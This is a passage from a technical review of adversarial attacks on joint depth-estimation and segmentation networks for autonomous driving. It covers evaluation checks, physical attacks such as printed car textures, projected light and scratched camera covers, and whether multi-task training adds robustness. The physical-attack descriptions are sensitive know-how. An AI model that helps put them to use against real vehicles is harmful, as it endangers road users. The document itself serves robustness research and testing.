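Halmosi and Jelasity tested the minimum-size attack ALMA prox on models trained half on clean images. On many images, it never reached its target of 99% wrong pixels, whatever the size of the perturbation. It did reach the target for models trained only on attacked images, even though these were more robust overall. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that masked gradients hampered the attack on the first group.

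Plotting a curve over several budgets also keeps the conclusion from depending on one convenient value of ε. The UPerNet that Matyasko and colleagues tested had a clean mIoU of 75.2, which their combined attack reduced to 64.4 at ε = 4, 36.3 at ε = 8 and 7.3 at ε = 12.

**Black-box transfer.** An attacker with full access can also use black-box attacks, so white-box attacks ought to do at least as much damage as black-box ones. If perturbations made on another network do more damage, the target's own gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend making these perturbations on a substitute network as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without the defence. For the network with the enlarged logits, the original network would be a perfect substitute, since both produce the same class maps.

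Attacks that only query the model test the same thing, but they can take more than 100,000 queries and currently perform poorly against models with random components. The comparison should also cover individual images, because an average can hide the ones that most need examining, where only the black-box attack succeeded.

An attack should do more damage than random noise of equal size, which uses no information about the model. If it doesn't, the gradients haven't helped it. Klingner and colleagues compared attacks with noise on a segmentation network trained with depth as an auxiliary task. The table gives Q in per cent, with equal root mean square changes.

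| Strength | Gaussian noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 52.2 |
| 16 | 28.0 | 14.5 |

FGSM passes at every strength, which shows that its gradients are useful but not that the attack is strong. The noise also has to match the attack's size. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a root mean square of only 0.58ε, whereas FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε. Randomly adding or subtracting exactly ε at each value is fairer. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, because even one that succeeds where the attack failed shows that the attack can be improved.

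The last check is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed. The attack must target the complete system, including the defence. If the defence first cleans the image with a filter that has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the filter normally but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

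*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports such a test for a depth model attacked with scratches on the camera lens. As a defence, the model was fine-tuned on images with simulated scratches. Scratches re-optimised against the fine-tuned model made night-time scenes look 20.2% farther away or 33.5% closer, compared with 23.0% and 32.4% for the original model. The paper lists each model's error on clean images separately from the shift that the attack adds, so readers can distinguish ordinary inaccuracy from vulnerability to the attack.

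### What to report for a joint model

After running several attacks, a tester should keep the worst result for each image rather than the results of the attack with the worst average. This is harder for joint models than for single-task ones, because the perturbation that is worst for the class map may not be the worst for the depth map. If a tester combines the lowest mIoU from one perturbation with the highest depth error from another, no single perturbation produced both results. To claim that both outputs failed together, a tester has to score both on the same altered image.

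A report on a joint model should state:

- the attacker's knowledge and goal, the norm and ε, and the scale of the colour values
- each attack's losses, task weights, number and size of steps and number of restarts
- the clean score of both outputs, in their original units
- the score of both outputs under three attacks (on segmentation, on depth and on both)
- the depth scaling, and whether the attack made objects look closer or farther away
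- damage at several budgets, and the results of the checks above, including any that failed

The code and the exact weights should be public too, so that others can try stronger attacks.

Testers often don't report how much an attack on one output damages the other. Mao and colleagues suggest that if an attack corrupts one task, a car can still rely on the other to prevent an accident. Their tables for single-task attacks on Cityscapes give only the attacked output's score, so readers can't check this. A tester can check it by scoring both outputs and comparing the damage to the untargeted one with the damage from random noise of the same size, since any disturbance to the image may do some harm.

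## Attacks through physical objects, light and lenses

Most of the attacks described so far edit the image after the camera has taken it. An attacker who can only alter an object in the scene, or the camera's lens, doesn't control individual pixels. The viewing angle, distance and light change between frames, and a printer reproduces colours only roughly. One fixed alteration has to work under all these conditions.

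### An objective averaged over viewpoints

Researchers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT):

minimise over T: average over t of L( f( A(x, T, t) ) )

T is the pattern on the object, and t is one combination of viewpoint, distance, lighting and printing error. A places the pattern in the image x as a camera would see it under t, f is the network, and L is low when the network makes the error the attacker wants. At each step, the attacker draws several combinations, averages the resulting gradients and updates the pattern once. A differentiable renderer, a graphics program that gradients can pass through, connects the image to the object's surface.

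A printed pattern has no perturbation budget ε. It may use any colour a printer can produce, but it has to stay on the object.

Distance also destroys fine detail. A patch that spans 100 by 100 pixels at 10 metres spans only 25 by 25 at 40 metres, so each camera pixel averages what used to be a block of 16. A pattern of tiny light and dark dots then turns grey. Attackers therefore penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, removed this penalty from an attack on object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object. The success rate in simulation fell from 77% to 64% on the detectors used to design the pattern.

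The averaging itself can make less difference. In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) attacked detectors under random changes of view and lighting. The detection score (mAP) fell to 15.4 when they averaged over such changes during optimisation, and to 17.9 when they didn't.

An attack with a large average effect can also fail from some viewpoints. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a pattern covering a simulated car shifted the car's predicted depth by 12.8 metres on average. The shift exceeded 20 metres at some viewing angles, so it must have been below the average at others. It also shrank as the camera moved away.

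### Patches, textures, light and scratches against depth

The first printed attacks on depth used flat patches. Those in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) worked in real scenes but were designed to corrupt the estimated depth only around the patch. The patches in *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) covered about 0.5% to 2% of a KITTI image. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) designed a small patch to change the estimated distance of the whole object it was stuck to, and used style transfer to make the patch look natural. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) changes the patch's outline to affect a larger area.

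A flat patch is hard to see from the side, so Zheng and colleagues covered the entire vehicle. Their attack, 3D2Fool, repeats one small square pattern across the surface, so the same pattern can fit a car, a bus or a pedestrian. It minimises the predicted inverse depth over the whole object, which pushes the object's predicted distance towards infinity.

Attackers can also place the patch on the road. According to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the AdvRM attack (NeurIPS 2024) disguises a patch as a road marking and exploits depth networks' heavy reliance on the road surface. This is consistent with an earlier digital result by Wong and colleagues, who made parts of a pedestrian disappear by perturbing only the pixels around the person.

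Two other attacks do not alter the object's surface. Kusakabe and colleagues projected a pattern of coloured light onto an object. Light can brighten a surface but not darken it, so the attacker has less freedom than with paint. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the attacker makes two straight scratches on the camera's protective cover. The scratches have almost no effect until a bright point of light, such as a headlight, hits them and creates a streak across the image. The attacker chooses an angle and a position for each scratch, so the attack has only four parameters.

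| Attack | Tested on | Altered area | Effect on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Cheng, Liang and colleagues) | Real vehicle, driving video | Small patch on the vehicle | Mean error above 6 m |
| Texture (Zheng and colleagues) | Simulator | Whole vehicle | 12.8 m on average; 50% of the vehicle's pixels off by more than 10 m |
| The same texture | Printed on a 1:24 model car | Whole model | 10.2 to 10.7 m on average; 40% to 42% of pixels off by more than 10 m |
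| Projected light (Kusakabe and colleagues) | Real projector and camera, 1:12 indoor scene | Surface of one object | Object moved about 69% of the way to the background |
| Scratches (*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*) | Streaks rendered onto driving images | Streak over or near the vehicle | Up to 32% closer or 36% farther |
| Scratches (same work) | Real covers, car driving towards fixed cameras | Streak over or near the vehicle | Up to about 30% farther, at 20 m |

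The 3D2Fool figures in the table are for Monodepth2, and the attack had less effect on other networks. In the simulator, the average shift was 10.3 metres for Depthhints, 6.8 for Manydepth and 2.2 for Robustdepth. With Robustdepth, only 3% of the vehicle's pixels were off by more than 10 metres. Robustdepth's training included simulated bad weather, which probably helped.

Optimisation accounts for only part of the shift, since a texture of random colours changed Monodepth2's estimate of the car's depth by 3.1 metres. Zheng and colleagues also retrained four earlier patch attacks and spread the resulting patterns over the car in the same way. The most effective shifted the estimate by 6.9 metres, and the one by Cheng, Liang and colleagues shifted it by 5.6 metres. This comparison favours 3D2Fool because the patches weren't designed to bend around a car body, and Zheng and colleagues note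 that they do worse this way than in their original papers.

The texture shifted the predicted depth by 8.4 metres on pedestrians and by 15.1 metres on buses, which are larger and so give the attacker more surface to cover.

The simulated cameras were only 3 to 15 metres from the vehicle. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in about a second, so it should already have reacted to an object that close. The tests provide little evidence about the greater distances at which a driver or planning system would normally start to brake.

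The direction in which the scratches cause the larger error depends on the network. On night images, optimised scratches made MonoDepth2 place vehicles 29% closer or 9% farther, while another network, DCPI-Depth, placed them 9% closer or 36% farther. Random scratches shifted the predictions by 3% to 8% at night, so the 9% shifts are only slightly larger than those produced without optimisation.

Scratches also have to work on cars the attacker hasn't seen, because nobody can adjust them once the camera is in use. On new scenes and vehicles in a similar position relative to the camera, they kept between 24% and 92% of their effect. Moderate engraving mistakes mattered less, and scratches with an angle error of 5 degrees kept at least 76% of their effect.

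### From the simulator to real cameras

Printing the 3D2Fool texture reduced its effect by about a fifth. The loss is small, but a model car is an easier test than a real one, without dirt, a moving camera or the air between the camera and a distant car. A small car photographed from nearby looks like a full-size car farther away. In BiTAA, a phone about 17 centimetres from a 1:30 model represented a camera 5 metres from a real car. An error of 10 metres on such a model is therefore a change in the network's depth estimate, on the scale of the full-size scene.

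Kusakabe and colleagues found a much larger gap between simulation and reality. In simulation, one optimised light pattern made the right half of a locker vanish from the depth map, but the error was far less severe when they projected the same pattern onto the real locker. They therefore dropped the simulator and tested every candidate pattern with the actual projector and camera. This method needs no gradients, but attacking Depth Anything v2, a recent depth network, took about 54,000 projections and photographs, with 32 candidates in each of 1,700 rounds.

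The camera and the object stayed still while that attack was optimised, so it only had to work from one viewpoint. The result shows that real light can mislead a modern depth network in one fixed arrangement. A camera on a passing car would record the pattern from many positions. The projected light was also plainly visible.

The scratched covers came closest to ordinary driving conditions. Two cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean one, filmed the same white SUV as it drove towards them. The experiment compared their predictions, so it measured how much the scratches changed the output, not the error against the true distance. The effect was strongest at about 20 metres and mostly confined to 15 to 30 metres. With the car's lights off at night, the predictions changed by only 0.1% for one network and 1.6% for another, which shows that the light caused the shift and not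 the scratched cover alone.

The direction of the depth error was less predictable than in the rendered images. With the depth network md4all, the scratched cover made the car's estimated distance larger by day and smaller at night. The cameras stayed still on a tripod, and nobody has tested the scratches behind a curved, coated windscreen.

In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratches on the lens shifted the estimated depth by about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night. For related attacks, the paper lists shifts of about 10 metres for Pi-Jack, which arranges objects in the scene to distort perspective cues, and 2.7 metres for LensAttack, which puts an extra lens in front of the camera. These physical tests used different distances, networks and ways of averaging, so the figures indicate only that all three attacks can cause errors of several metres.

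### Segmentation

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving Against Real-World Adversarial Patch Attacks*, optimised patches for roadside billboards and tested them on Cityscapes images, in a driving simulator and as a printed billboard outdoors. The patches were notably less effective in the real world, and the team questioned how much such attacks matter in practice for segmentation in cars.

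A billboard has to corrupt the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. Attacking with a texture on the target itself is easier, because the texture only has to change the labels of the surface it is on. The 2026 framework by Liu and colleagues uses such a texture to attack segmentation and object detection together.

They covered a simulated car with a texture and lowered the average probability of the class "vehicle" over the car's pixels:

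L = Σ P·m / Σ m

P is the predicted probability at each pixel, and m is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. A second loss simultaneously lowers the confidence of the detector Swin-T. Because the two tasks' gradients often conflict, the attack realigns them separately in each small square of the texture before combining them. The gradients may conflict on the car's door but not on its roof, and a single correction for the whole texture would average out such differences.

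The table gives the simulation results. The first column of scores is the detector's average precision (AP), and the other three are the car's IoU for three segmentation networks. Only KNet was used in the optimisation.

| Texture optimised against | Swin-T detector | KNet | SAN | MaskFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal car) | 93.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| Two detectors | 41.5 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 54.7 |
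| Detector and KNet, gradients summed | 57.1 | 59.4 | 77.6 | 36.6 |
| Detector and KNet, gradients realigned | 46.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 | 27.1 |

Adding segmentation to the attack weakened it only slightly against the detector and lowered KNet's IoU from 71.4 to 37.9. The texture transferred very unevenly to the other two networks. SAN still outlined most of the car, while MaskFormer missed more of it than KNet, the network the attack was designed for. This can be a sign of a weak white-box attack, but MaskFormer may just be easier to attack, since even the texture made for detectors alone cut its IoU to 54.7.

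These scores cover one class and one object, so they aren't comparable with the mIoU figures for whole street scenes. Liu and colleagues also printed a texture on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 model car, but they report results only for detectors. The printed texture succeeded against them in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 77% to 82% in the simulator. Whether it also causes segmentation errors remains untested.

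### Two tasks, but not depth and segmentation

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues used a different texture to attack detection and depth. They replaced the segmentation loss with the average inverse depth over the car, again to make the car blend into the background. Realigning the gradients improved the attack on both outputs compared with summing them. With realigned gradients, the detector's AP fell from 93.8 to 46.1 and the depth error was 56.7. With summed gradients, the AP was 64.5 and the depth error was 20.4. A texture made only for detectors caused a depth error of 7.9.

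The paper defines depth error as the difference from the prediction for a normal car and gives no unit, so the figures can be used to rank the three textures but can't be read as metres. They also come from DPT, the depth network that the attack was optimised against, so the experiment doesn't show whether the depth error transfers to other networks.

BiTAA attacks the same two tasks with a more controlled goal. Zhang, Zhou and Yin represent the car as a cloud of small coloured blobs, a method called 3D Gaussian splatting, and let the attack change each blob's position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. Penalties keep the shape close to the original. One part of the loss suppresses the detector's confidence, and the other sets the depth error:

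L(depth) = average over the car of ( log d − log d₀ − sβ )²

Here d is the predicted depth, d₀ is the prediction for the unaltered car, s is +1 for farther or −1 for closer, and β sets the size of the shift. The largest β used was 0.10, which makes a car appear 10.5% farther or 9.5% closer, so a car at 12 metres would appear at 13.3 or 10.9 metres. In simulation, the measured shift followed the chosen β almost exactly.

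This modest target probably explains why the depth error (Abs Rel) rose only 6%, from 0.188 to 0.199. The effect on detection was much larger, but its size is uncertain. mAP fell from 74.7 to 15.0 according to the paper's main table, but to 6.1 according to its text. In the same depth test, 3D2Fool raised Abs Rel only to 0.195, although in its own evaluation it had shifted the estimated distance to cars by more than 10 metres. The two papers used different measures and partly different networks, so they give very different impressions of how strong 3D2Fool is.

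Zhang, Zhou and Yin also made textures for one task and measured the damage to the other. Textures made for detection raised the depth error by 17% on average, while textures made for depth lowered the detection score by only 5.6%. They conclude that attacks transfer about three times as well from detection to depth as the other way round. But the two percentages measure different things, and the depth textures were a mild attack because they aimed for a depth shift of at most 10%. The detection textures also raised the depth error nearly three times as much as the combined attack did, although the combined attack aimed at depth directly. Sobh and colleagues found the opposite pattern of transfer in a driving network where both tasks shared an encoder.

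For the real-world test, Zhang, Zhou and Yin printed the texture on an office printer and stuck it to the 1:30 model. In photographs from four viewpoints, the detector's confidence fell or it misclassified the car as an umbrella, a bicycle or a sink. The depth maps changed visibly on the car's body, but the paper gives no error figures for them. Printing can reproduce only the optimised car's colours, not the small changes to its shape.

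None of these studies attacks depth and segmentation together with one physical alteration, in simulation or on a real scene. The two-task attacks also target separate networks rather than a joint model with a shared encoder. Digital attacks suggest that an attack on one task does more damage to the other when the two share an encoder, so a printed texture made for one output might well corrupt both. A tester could check this by running a joint model on existing photographs of a textured car and scoring both the depth and segmentation maps.

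### From a wrong frame to a wrong decision

All the errors above are errors in a network's output. A vehicle combines many frames, and often several sensors, before it brakes or steers.

Video helps most against errors that come and go, because a tracker can smooth them out. A texture stays on its car in every frame, so it can cause a steady error that smoothing won't remove. Whether that error is dangerous can depend on how the system measures speed. Suppose a stationary car always appears 30% too far away, and a vehicle approaches it at 10 metres per second. When the car is 20 metres away, its predicted distance is 26 metres. If the system computes the closing speed from predicted distances, it gets 13 metres per second, and the estimated time to collision is 26/13 = 2 seconds, which is correct. If it takes its speed from the wheels instead, it gets 2.6 seconds and may brake too late.

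The mismatch between the two speeds could also reveal the attack, at least for objects known to be stationary. A shift that exists only at certain distances is easier to notice. If the scratched lens makes a car 20 metres away appear to be 26 metres away, and the shift disappears by the time the car is 15 metres away, the car seems to get 11 metres closer when it has actually got 5 metres closer.

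3D2Fool shifted the predictions of Manydepth, a depth network that uses several frames, by an average of 6.8 metres, about half as much as those of Monodepth2. This is still large, and the two networks differ in other ways, so the use of several frames may not explain the difference. For patches, the best evidence that an error can persist is the driving video by Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in which the mean error stayed above 6 metres while the vehicle was moving.

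A second camera doesn't guarantee protection. In another test from *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a scratched cover on one side of a commercial stereo camera created a false surface at about 2 metres, where the real surface was 21 metres away. Stereo cameras estimate depth by matching points between two images, and a streak in only one of them can cause wrong matches.

Lidar and radar measure distance with their own laser pulses or radio waves. A printed pattern, a projected image or a scratched camera lens doesn't change how long these signals take to return. Whether the vehicle gets the right distance then depends on how much weight it gives each sensor when they disagree. An attacker can also target several sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed 3D-printed objects to fool systems that combine a camera with lidar. They altered only the objects' shape, which changes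 both the camera image and the lidar points.

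## Does learning both tasks make a model harder to fool?

A joint model could resist attacks better than separate networks because one perturbation has to corrupt two outputs. Training on one task might also give the encoder features that protect the other task's output, even when the attacker targets only that output. Studies from 2020 reported both benefits, but a much larger study in 2022 found that they often disappeared with other attacks, perturbation budgets and encoders. Together, the results suggest that learning segmentation sometimes makes depth estimation more robust, while learning depth does little to protect segmentation from strong attacks.

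### Depth in training, segmentation at test time

Klingner and colleagues used depth only as an auxiliary task in training. They trained their network on Cityscapes for segmentation and on KITTI video for self-supervised depth, then compared it with a network of the same design that had learned only segmentation. The table shows the results under FGSM, where Q is the share of the clean mIoU that remains. The mIoU values are calculated from Q and the clean scores.

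| FGSM strength | Q, segmentation only | Q, with depth in training | mIoU, segmentation only | mIoU, with depth in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 63.5% | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 29.6% | 52.2% | 18.8 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 9.6% | 31.9% | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| 16 | 2.4% | 14.5% | 1.5 | 9.8 |

At attack strength 4, the network trained with depth has nearly twice the mIoU of the network trained without it. It is also more accurate on clean images. Klingner and colleagues found the same ordering under PGD, though they show it only as curves.

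FGSM takes a single step, so this gap may not survive a stronger attack such as Houdini.

The comparison also changes two things at once. Learning depth brought in 28,937 KITTI images, nearly ten times the 2,975 Cityscapes images used for segmentation. The encoder's update was

g = (1 − λ) · g(depth) + λ · g(segmentation)

so at λ = 1 the depth decoder had no influence on the encoder's weights through its gradients. Clean mIoU still stayed above that of the network trained only on segmentation. Klingner and colleagues explain this by the encoder's batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics from the training images and therefore still reflected the KITTI pictures. They conclude that at least part of the benefit comes from the additional data.

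The robustness results also suggest that learning depth is not the main cause of the gain. The network in the table used λ = 0.1, which gives depth nine times the weight of segmentation, but networks with λ = 0.3 and 0.6 gained about as much robustness on Cityscapes. If learning depth were the main cause, the gain would probably shrink as depth had less influence on the encoder. Attacking the network with λ = 1 would help to separate the two explanations, because its encoder processed the KITTI images without learning from the depth loss.

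### The theorem behind the claim

Mao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why joint models should be more robust. As in FGSM, they treat the loss as linear for small changes to the image, but they limit the total squared change (ℓ2) rather than the change to each colour value. An attacker can then raise a loss by at most ε times the length of its gradient. They define the model's vulnerability as the average of this maximum rise over all images.

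Let r₁ and r₂ be the gradients of the two task losses with respect to the image. The attacker raises the average of the two losses, whose gradient is R = (r₁ + r₂)/2. Its squared length is

‖R‖² = ¼ · (‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖² + 2 r₁·r₂)

Suppose both gradients have the same average squared length σ², and let their correlation ρ be the average of r₁·r₂ divided by σ². The average of ‖R‖² is then

¼ · (2σ² + 2ρσ²) = σ² · (1 + ρ)/2

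Taking the square root shows that the vulnerability of the averaged loss is

√((1 + ρ)/2)

times that of a single task. (Strictly, this is an upper limit, because a vector's average length can't exceed the square root of its average squared length.) With M tasks and the same correlation between every pair, the factor becomes

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

| Correlation ρ | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 11 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
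|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mao and colleagues note that with infinitely many uncorrelated tasks, no adversarial example could fool them all. But if the tasks are even slightly correlated, the factor levels off at √ρ as tasks are added. At ρ = 0.5, five tasks already give most of the available protection.

When an attacker adds two gradients of equal length, each loss rises by a fraction of its maximum possible rise, and that fraction equals the theorem's factor for two tasks. The theorem therefore describes a real limit on the attacker, who usually can't damage both outputs as much as they could damage either one alone.

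To test the idea, Mao and colleagues treated each pixel of a segmentation map as a separate task. They took a trained Cityscapes network, selected random subsets of its output pixels and averaged the results over 20 selections. As the number of pixels grew, the joint gradient became shorter and accuracy under attack rose. The benefit grew fastest when few pixels were selected, which tend to lie far apart and so are less correlated.

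### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem assumes that the tasks have gradients of similar size. If two uncorrelated gradients have lengths 1 and 10, the length of their average is

½ · √(1² + 10²) ≈ 5.0

Adding the second task therefore raises the model's vulnerability fivefold. For uncorrelated tasks, vulnerability rises whenever the new gradient is more than √3 (about 1.7) times as long as the old one. Switching the depth loss from metres to millimetres can push the gradient past this threshold.

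Mao and colleagues ran into this problem when they added tasks one by one on Taskonomy. The joint gradient generally became shorter, but adding depth made it longer. They attribute this to depth's large range of values.

The result also depends on whether the losses are averaged or summed. For two uncorrelated tasks of equal size, the attacker can raise the average loss by 0.71 times as much as they could raise the loss of a single task, and the sum by 1.41 times as much. The attack therefore does less damage per task but more in total. Which measure matters depends on whether the car can still drive safely with one damaged output.

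The protection from a second task also depends on the choice of norm. The proof uses the ℓ2 norm "without loss of generality", but most attacks on images limit the change to each colour value separately (ℓ∞). The possible rise in the loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose the two tasks depend on different colour values, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, but its entries still add up to 1, the same as for either task alone. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both values by the full ε, so the second task gives no protection. It gives some protection when both tasks depend on the same colour values and their gradients there have opposite signs.

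The argument also assumes that each task's gradient averages to zero because training has converged. Convergence makes the gradient with respect to the weights average to zero, but not the gradient with respect to the pixels. The argument doesn't need this assumption if ρ is defined, as above, from the products r₁·r₂ rather than from covariances.

The largest gap concerns attacks on a single task. An attacker who wants only a wrong class map follows the segmentation gradient r₁ and has no reason to average it with another task's gradient. Adding a depth decoder to a finished segmentation network wouldn't change r₁. A joint model can resist this attack better only if learning depth changes the encoder so that r₁ is shorter or the loss is harder to raise over larger distances. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens, because the theorem compares attacks on different numbers of tasks,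 not models with different training.

### Small gains on street scenes

In their Cityscapes experiments, Mao and colleagues trained each network for a main task and gave the auxiliary tasks a small weight. They then attacked only the main task, with ε = 4. The baseline was their single-task networks, whose scores under a series of attacks appear in the section on scoring.

Adding segmentation reduced the depth error by about 10% to 11%, from 10.8 to 9.7 under 100 steps of PGD and from 12.0 to 10.7 under the attack with momentum. The clean error was nearly the same, 1.80 for the single-task network and 1.79 for the joint one. Both attacks still raised the joint model's error to more than five times its clean value.

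For segmentation, the best reported gain under the 100-step attacks was 1.2 points of mIoU, from 5.0 to 6.2 under Houdini, and under 10 steps of PGD it was 1.7 points. Both gains seem to come from a network that learned to reconstruct its input image, not from the one trained only on depth and segmentation. Houdini had lowered the single-task network's score by more than 43 points, so a gain this small hardly matters to anyone who depends on the class map. It could also be partly chance, since the paper gives one score per model and doesn't show how scores vary over repeated training runs.

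Mao and colleagues also attacked all of a model's outputs at once, using a larger network:

| Trained on | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Clean depth error | Attacked depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 44.8 | 15.8 | 1.82 | 6.81 |
| Segmentation and depth | 46.5 | 16.0 | 1.78 | 6.08 |
| Segmentation, depth and image reconstruction | 45.8 | 16.4 | 1.96 | 5.81 |

This test favours the joint models because the attack on a single-task network can use its whole budget against one output, while the attack on a joint model has to split its budget across outputs. Even so, adding depth estimation raised the mIoU under attack by only 0.3 points. The depth error fell by 11%, and by 15% with the third task.

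### The 110 task pairs

The broadest support for the claim comes from Taskonomy, where Mao and colleagues combined each of 11 main tasks with each of the 10 others as an auxiliary task. They attacked the main task of each of these 110 models with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 4. They report that the auxiliary task improved performance under attack in 90 models, by 10% on average over all pairs, and on clean images in 70. (The printed percentages show an improvement under attack in only 88.)

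Depth and segmentation were among the most successful pairs. Adding depth as an auxiliary task raised segmentation mIoU under attack from 13.4 to 19.3, and adding segmentation cut depth error under attack by 59%. No other auxiliary task helped either one as much.

The way the weights were chosen inflates the count. Each pair was trained with auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01, and whichever did better under attack was kept, while the single-task baseline was trained only once. If all three runs differed only by chance, one of the two joint runs would still be the best in two thirds of cases, so about 73 of the 110 pairs would show an improvement.

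The observed count is higher than 73, but the pairs aren't independent. All ten models for a given main task are compared with the same baseline, so one baseline run that happens to do badly can produce ten apparent improvements. In four of the 11 main tasks, including segmentation, all ten auxiliary tasks helped.

For all 11 models whose main task is Euclidean depth, the straight-line distance from the camera, the printed error is lower under attack than on clean images. Either a unit in the table is wrong or the attack didn't work. The comparison with segmentation above uses the other depth task, z-buffer depth, which measures distance along the camera's viewing direction and doesn't have this problem.

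### Ghamizi's larger test

Ghamizi and colleagues tested these conclusions in more settings. They trained 935 multi-task models on Taskonomy, by default with a ResNet-18 encoder and equal task weights. Their standard attack was PGD with 25 steps at ε = 8, twice the budget in the 110-pair test. They left out Cityscapes because, they argue, its images vary less and segmentation models trained on it are weak even against single-task attacks. Their study therefore doesn't directly test the results for street scenes.

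In this study, the earlier conclusions held under ℓ2 attacks, but extra tasks gave no reliable protection under ℓ∞ attacks, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The example with two colour values shows one way this could happen, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

The results also depended on the attack budget and the encoder. Ghamizi and colleagues tried budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and found no reliable benefit from learning both tasks above 4. They also compared three families of encoders and three sizes of ResNet. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the joint models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task. These encoders are closer in size to those a developer might deploy.

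The authors also write that single-task models were never more vulnerable than joint ones under ℓ∞ attacks, but their own tables contradict this. The next table counts how many of four auxiliary tasks, weighted equally with the main task, lowered the main task's relative vulnerability v, which is the average proportional increase in its error. APGD adapts its step size, and WGD reweights the tasks at every step.

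| Main task | PGD | APGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Z-buffer depth | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Euclidean depth | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Surface normals | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Occlusion edges | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

About half the auxiliary tasks helped, as one would expect if they made no difference on average. But the effect depended on the main task. Surface normals benefited from all four auxiliary tasks under every attack, while segmentation hardly ever benefited. For occlusion edges, every auxiliary task helped under PGD but hurt under APGD, so testing only with PGD would have led to the opposite conclusion.

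Under APGD, adding Euclidean depth as an auxiliary task reduced the vulnerability of z-buffer depth from 23.9 to 13.5, more than any other auxiliary task did, although the two tasks are almost the same. The theorem predicts that uncorrelated tasks help most, but it applies to attacks on all tasks together. For an attack on one task, a closely related auxiliary task may be the better choice.

### Which task makes the model vulnerable

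Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They define a task's marginal vulnerability as the change in the vulnerability of the joint loss when the attacker adds that task to the targets. With equal weights, they prove that this change is at most

ε · (‖r_new‖ + max ‖rᵢ‖)

where r_new is the new task's gradient, the rᵢ are the gradients of the tasks already under attack, and all lengths are averages over images. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the bound.

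The right-hand side is always positive, though, so the bound alone can't identify a task that reduces vulnerability. The triangle inequality gives a tighter one. If R is the joint gradient of the N existing tasks, the new joint gradient is (N·R + r_new)/(N + 1), and the change in vulnerability is at most

ε · (‖r_new‖ − ‖R‖) / (N + 1)

A new task can therefore raise the vulnerability of the averaged loss only if the task's gradient is longer than the current joint gradient. This supports the paper's main idea but not its claim that the number of tasks is irrelevant, because the possible increase shrinks as N grows. For the gradients of length 1 and 10, the actual increase is 4.0ε, compared with 4.5ε under the tighter bound and 11ε under the original one.

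To test the idea, Ghamizi and colleagues trained models on five tasks and then added the tasks to the attack one at a time. The models often became more vulnerable, and in the four examples they show, segmentation was the main cause. The experiment changes only the targets and not the model, so it contradicts the general claim that more targets make an attack harder, but it doesn't show whether training on more tasks is harmful.

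Vulnerability is also measured in two ways. Segmentation contributed most to the rise in the joint loss, but it had the lowest relative vulnerability in the PGD results, between 0.8 and 1.0 compared with 5 to 23 for the other tasks. Under the advice to add less vulnerable auxiliary tasks, segmentation is therefore a good choice if judged by relative vulnerability, but not if judged by its contribution to the joint loss.

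### Tuning the weights

Most developers don't train a joint model with equal weights. Ghamizi and colleagues also tested pairs with weights that earlier researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Tuning lowered the main task's vulnerability to PGD in all 20 pairs. For segmentation with depth as the auxiliary task, v fell from 0.86 to 0.52, compared with 0.82 for the network that learned segmentation alone.

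The benefit disappeared under the stronger attacks. Under APGD, tuning lowered vulnerability in 11 pairs, left it unchanged in 1 and raised it in 8, in one case from 160 to 378. WGD also removed the benefit, though it is uncertain what makes that attack strong.

The authors explain the gain under PGD by saying that attacks concentrate on dominant tasks and that tuning makes those tasks less dominant. This could explain the results for attacks on the summed loss, but not for attacks on a single task, because those don't use the other task's loss and PGD's sign step ignores the scale of the loss. Gradient masking, which the authors also suggest, fits the results better.

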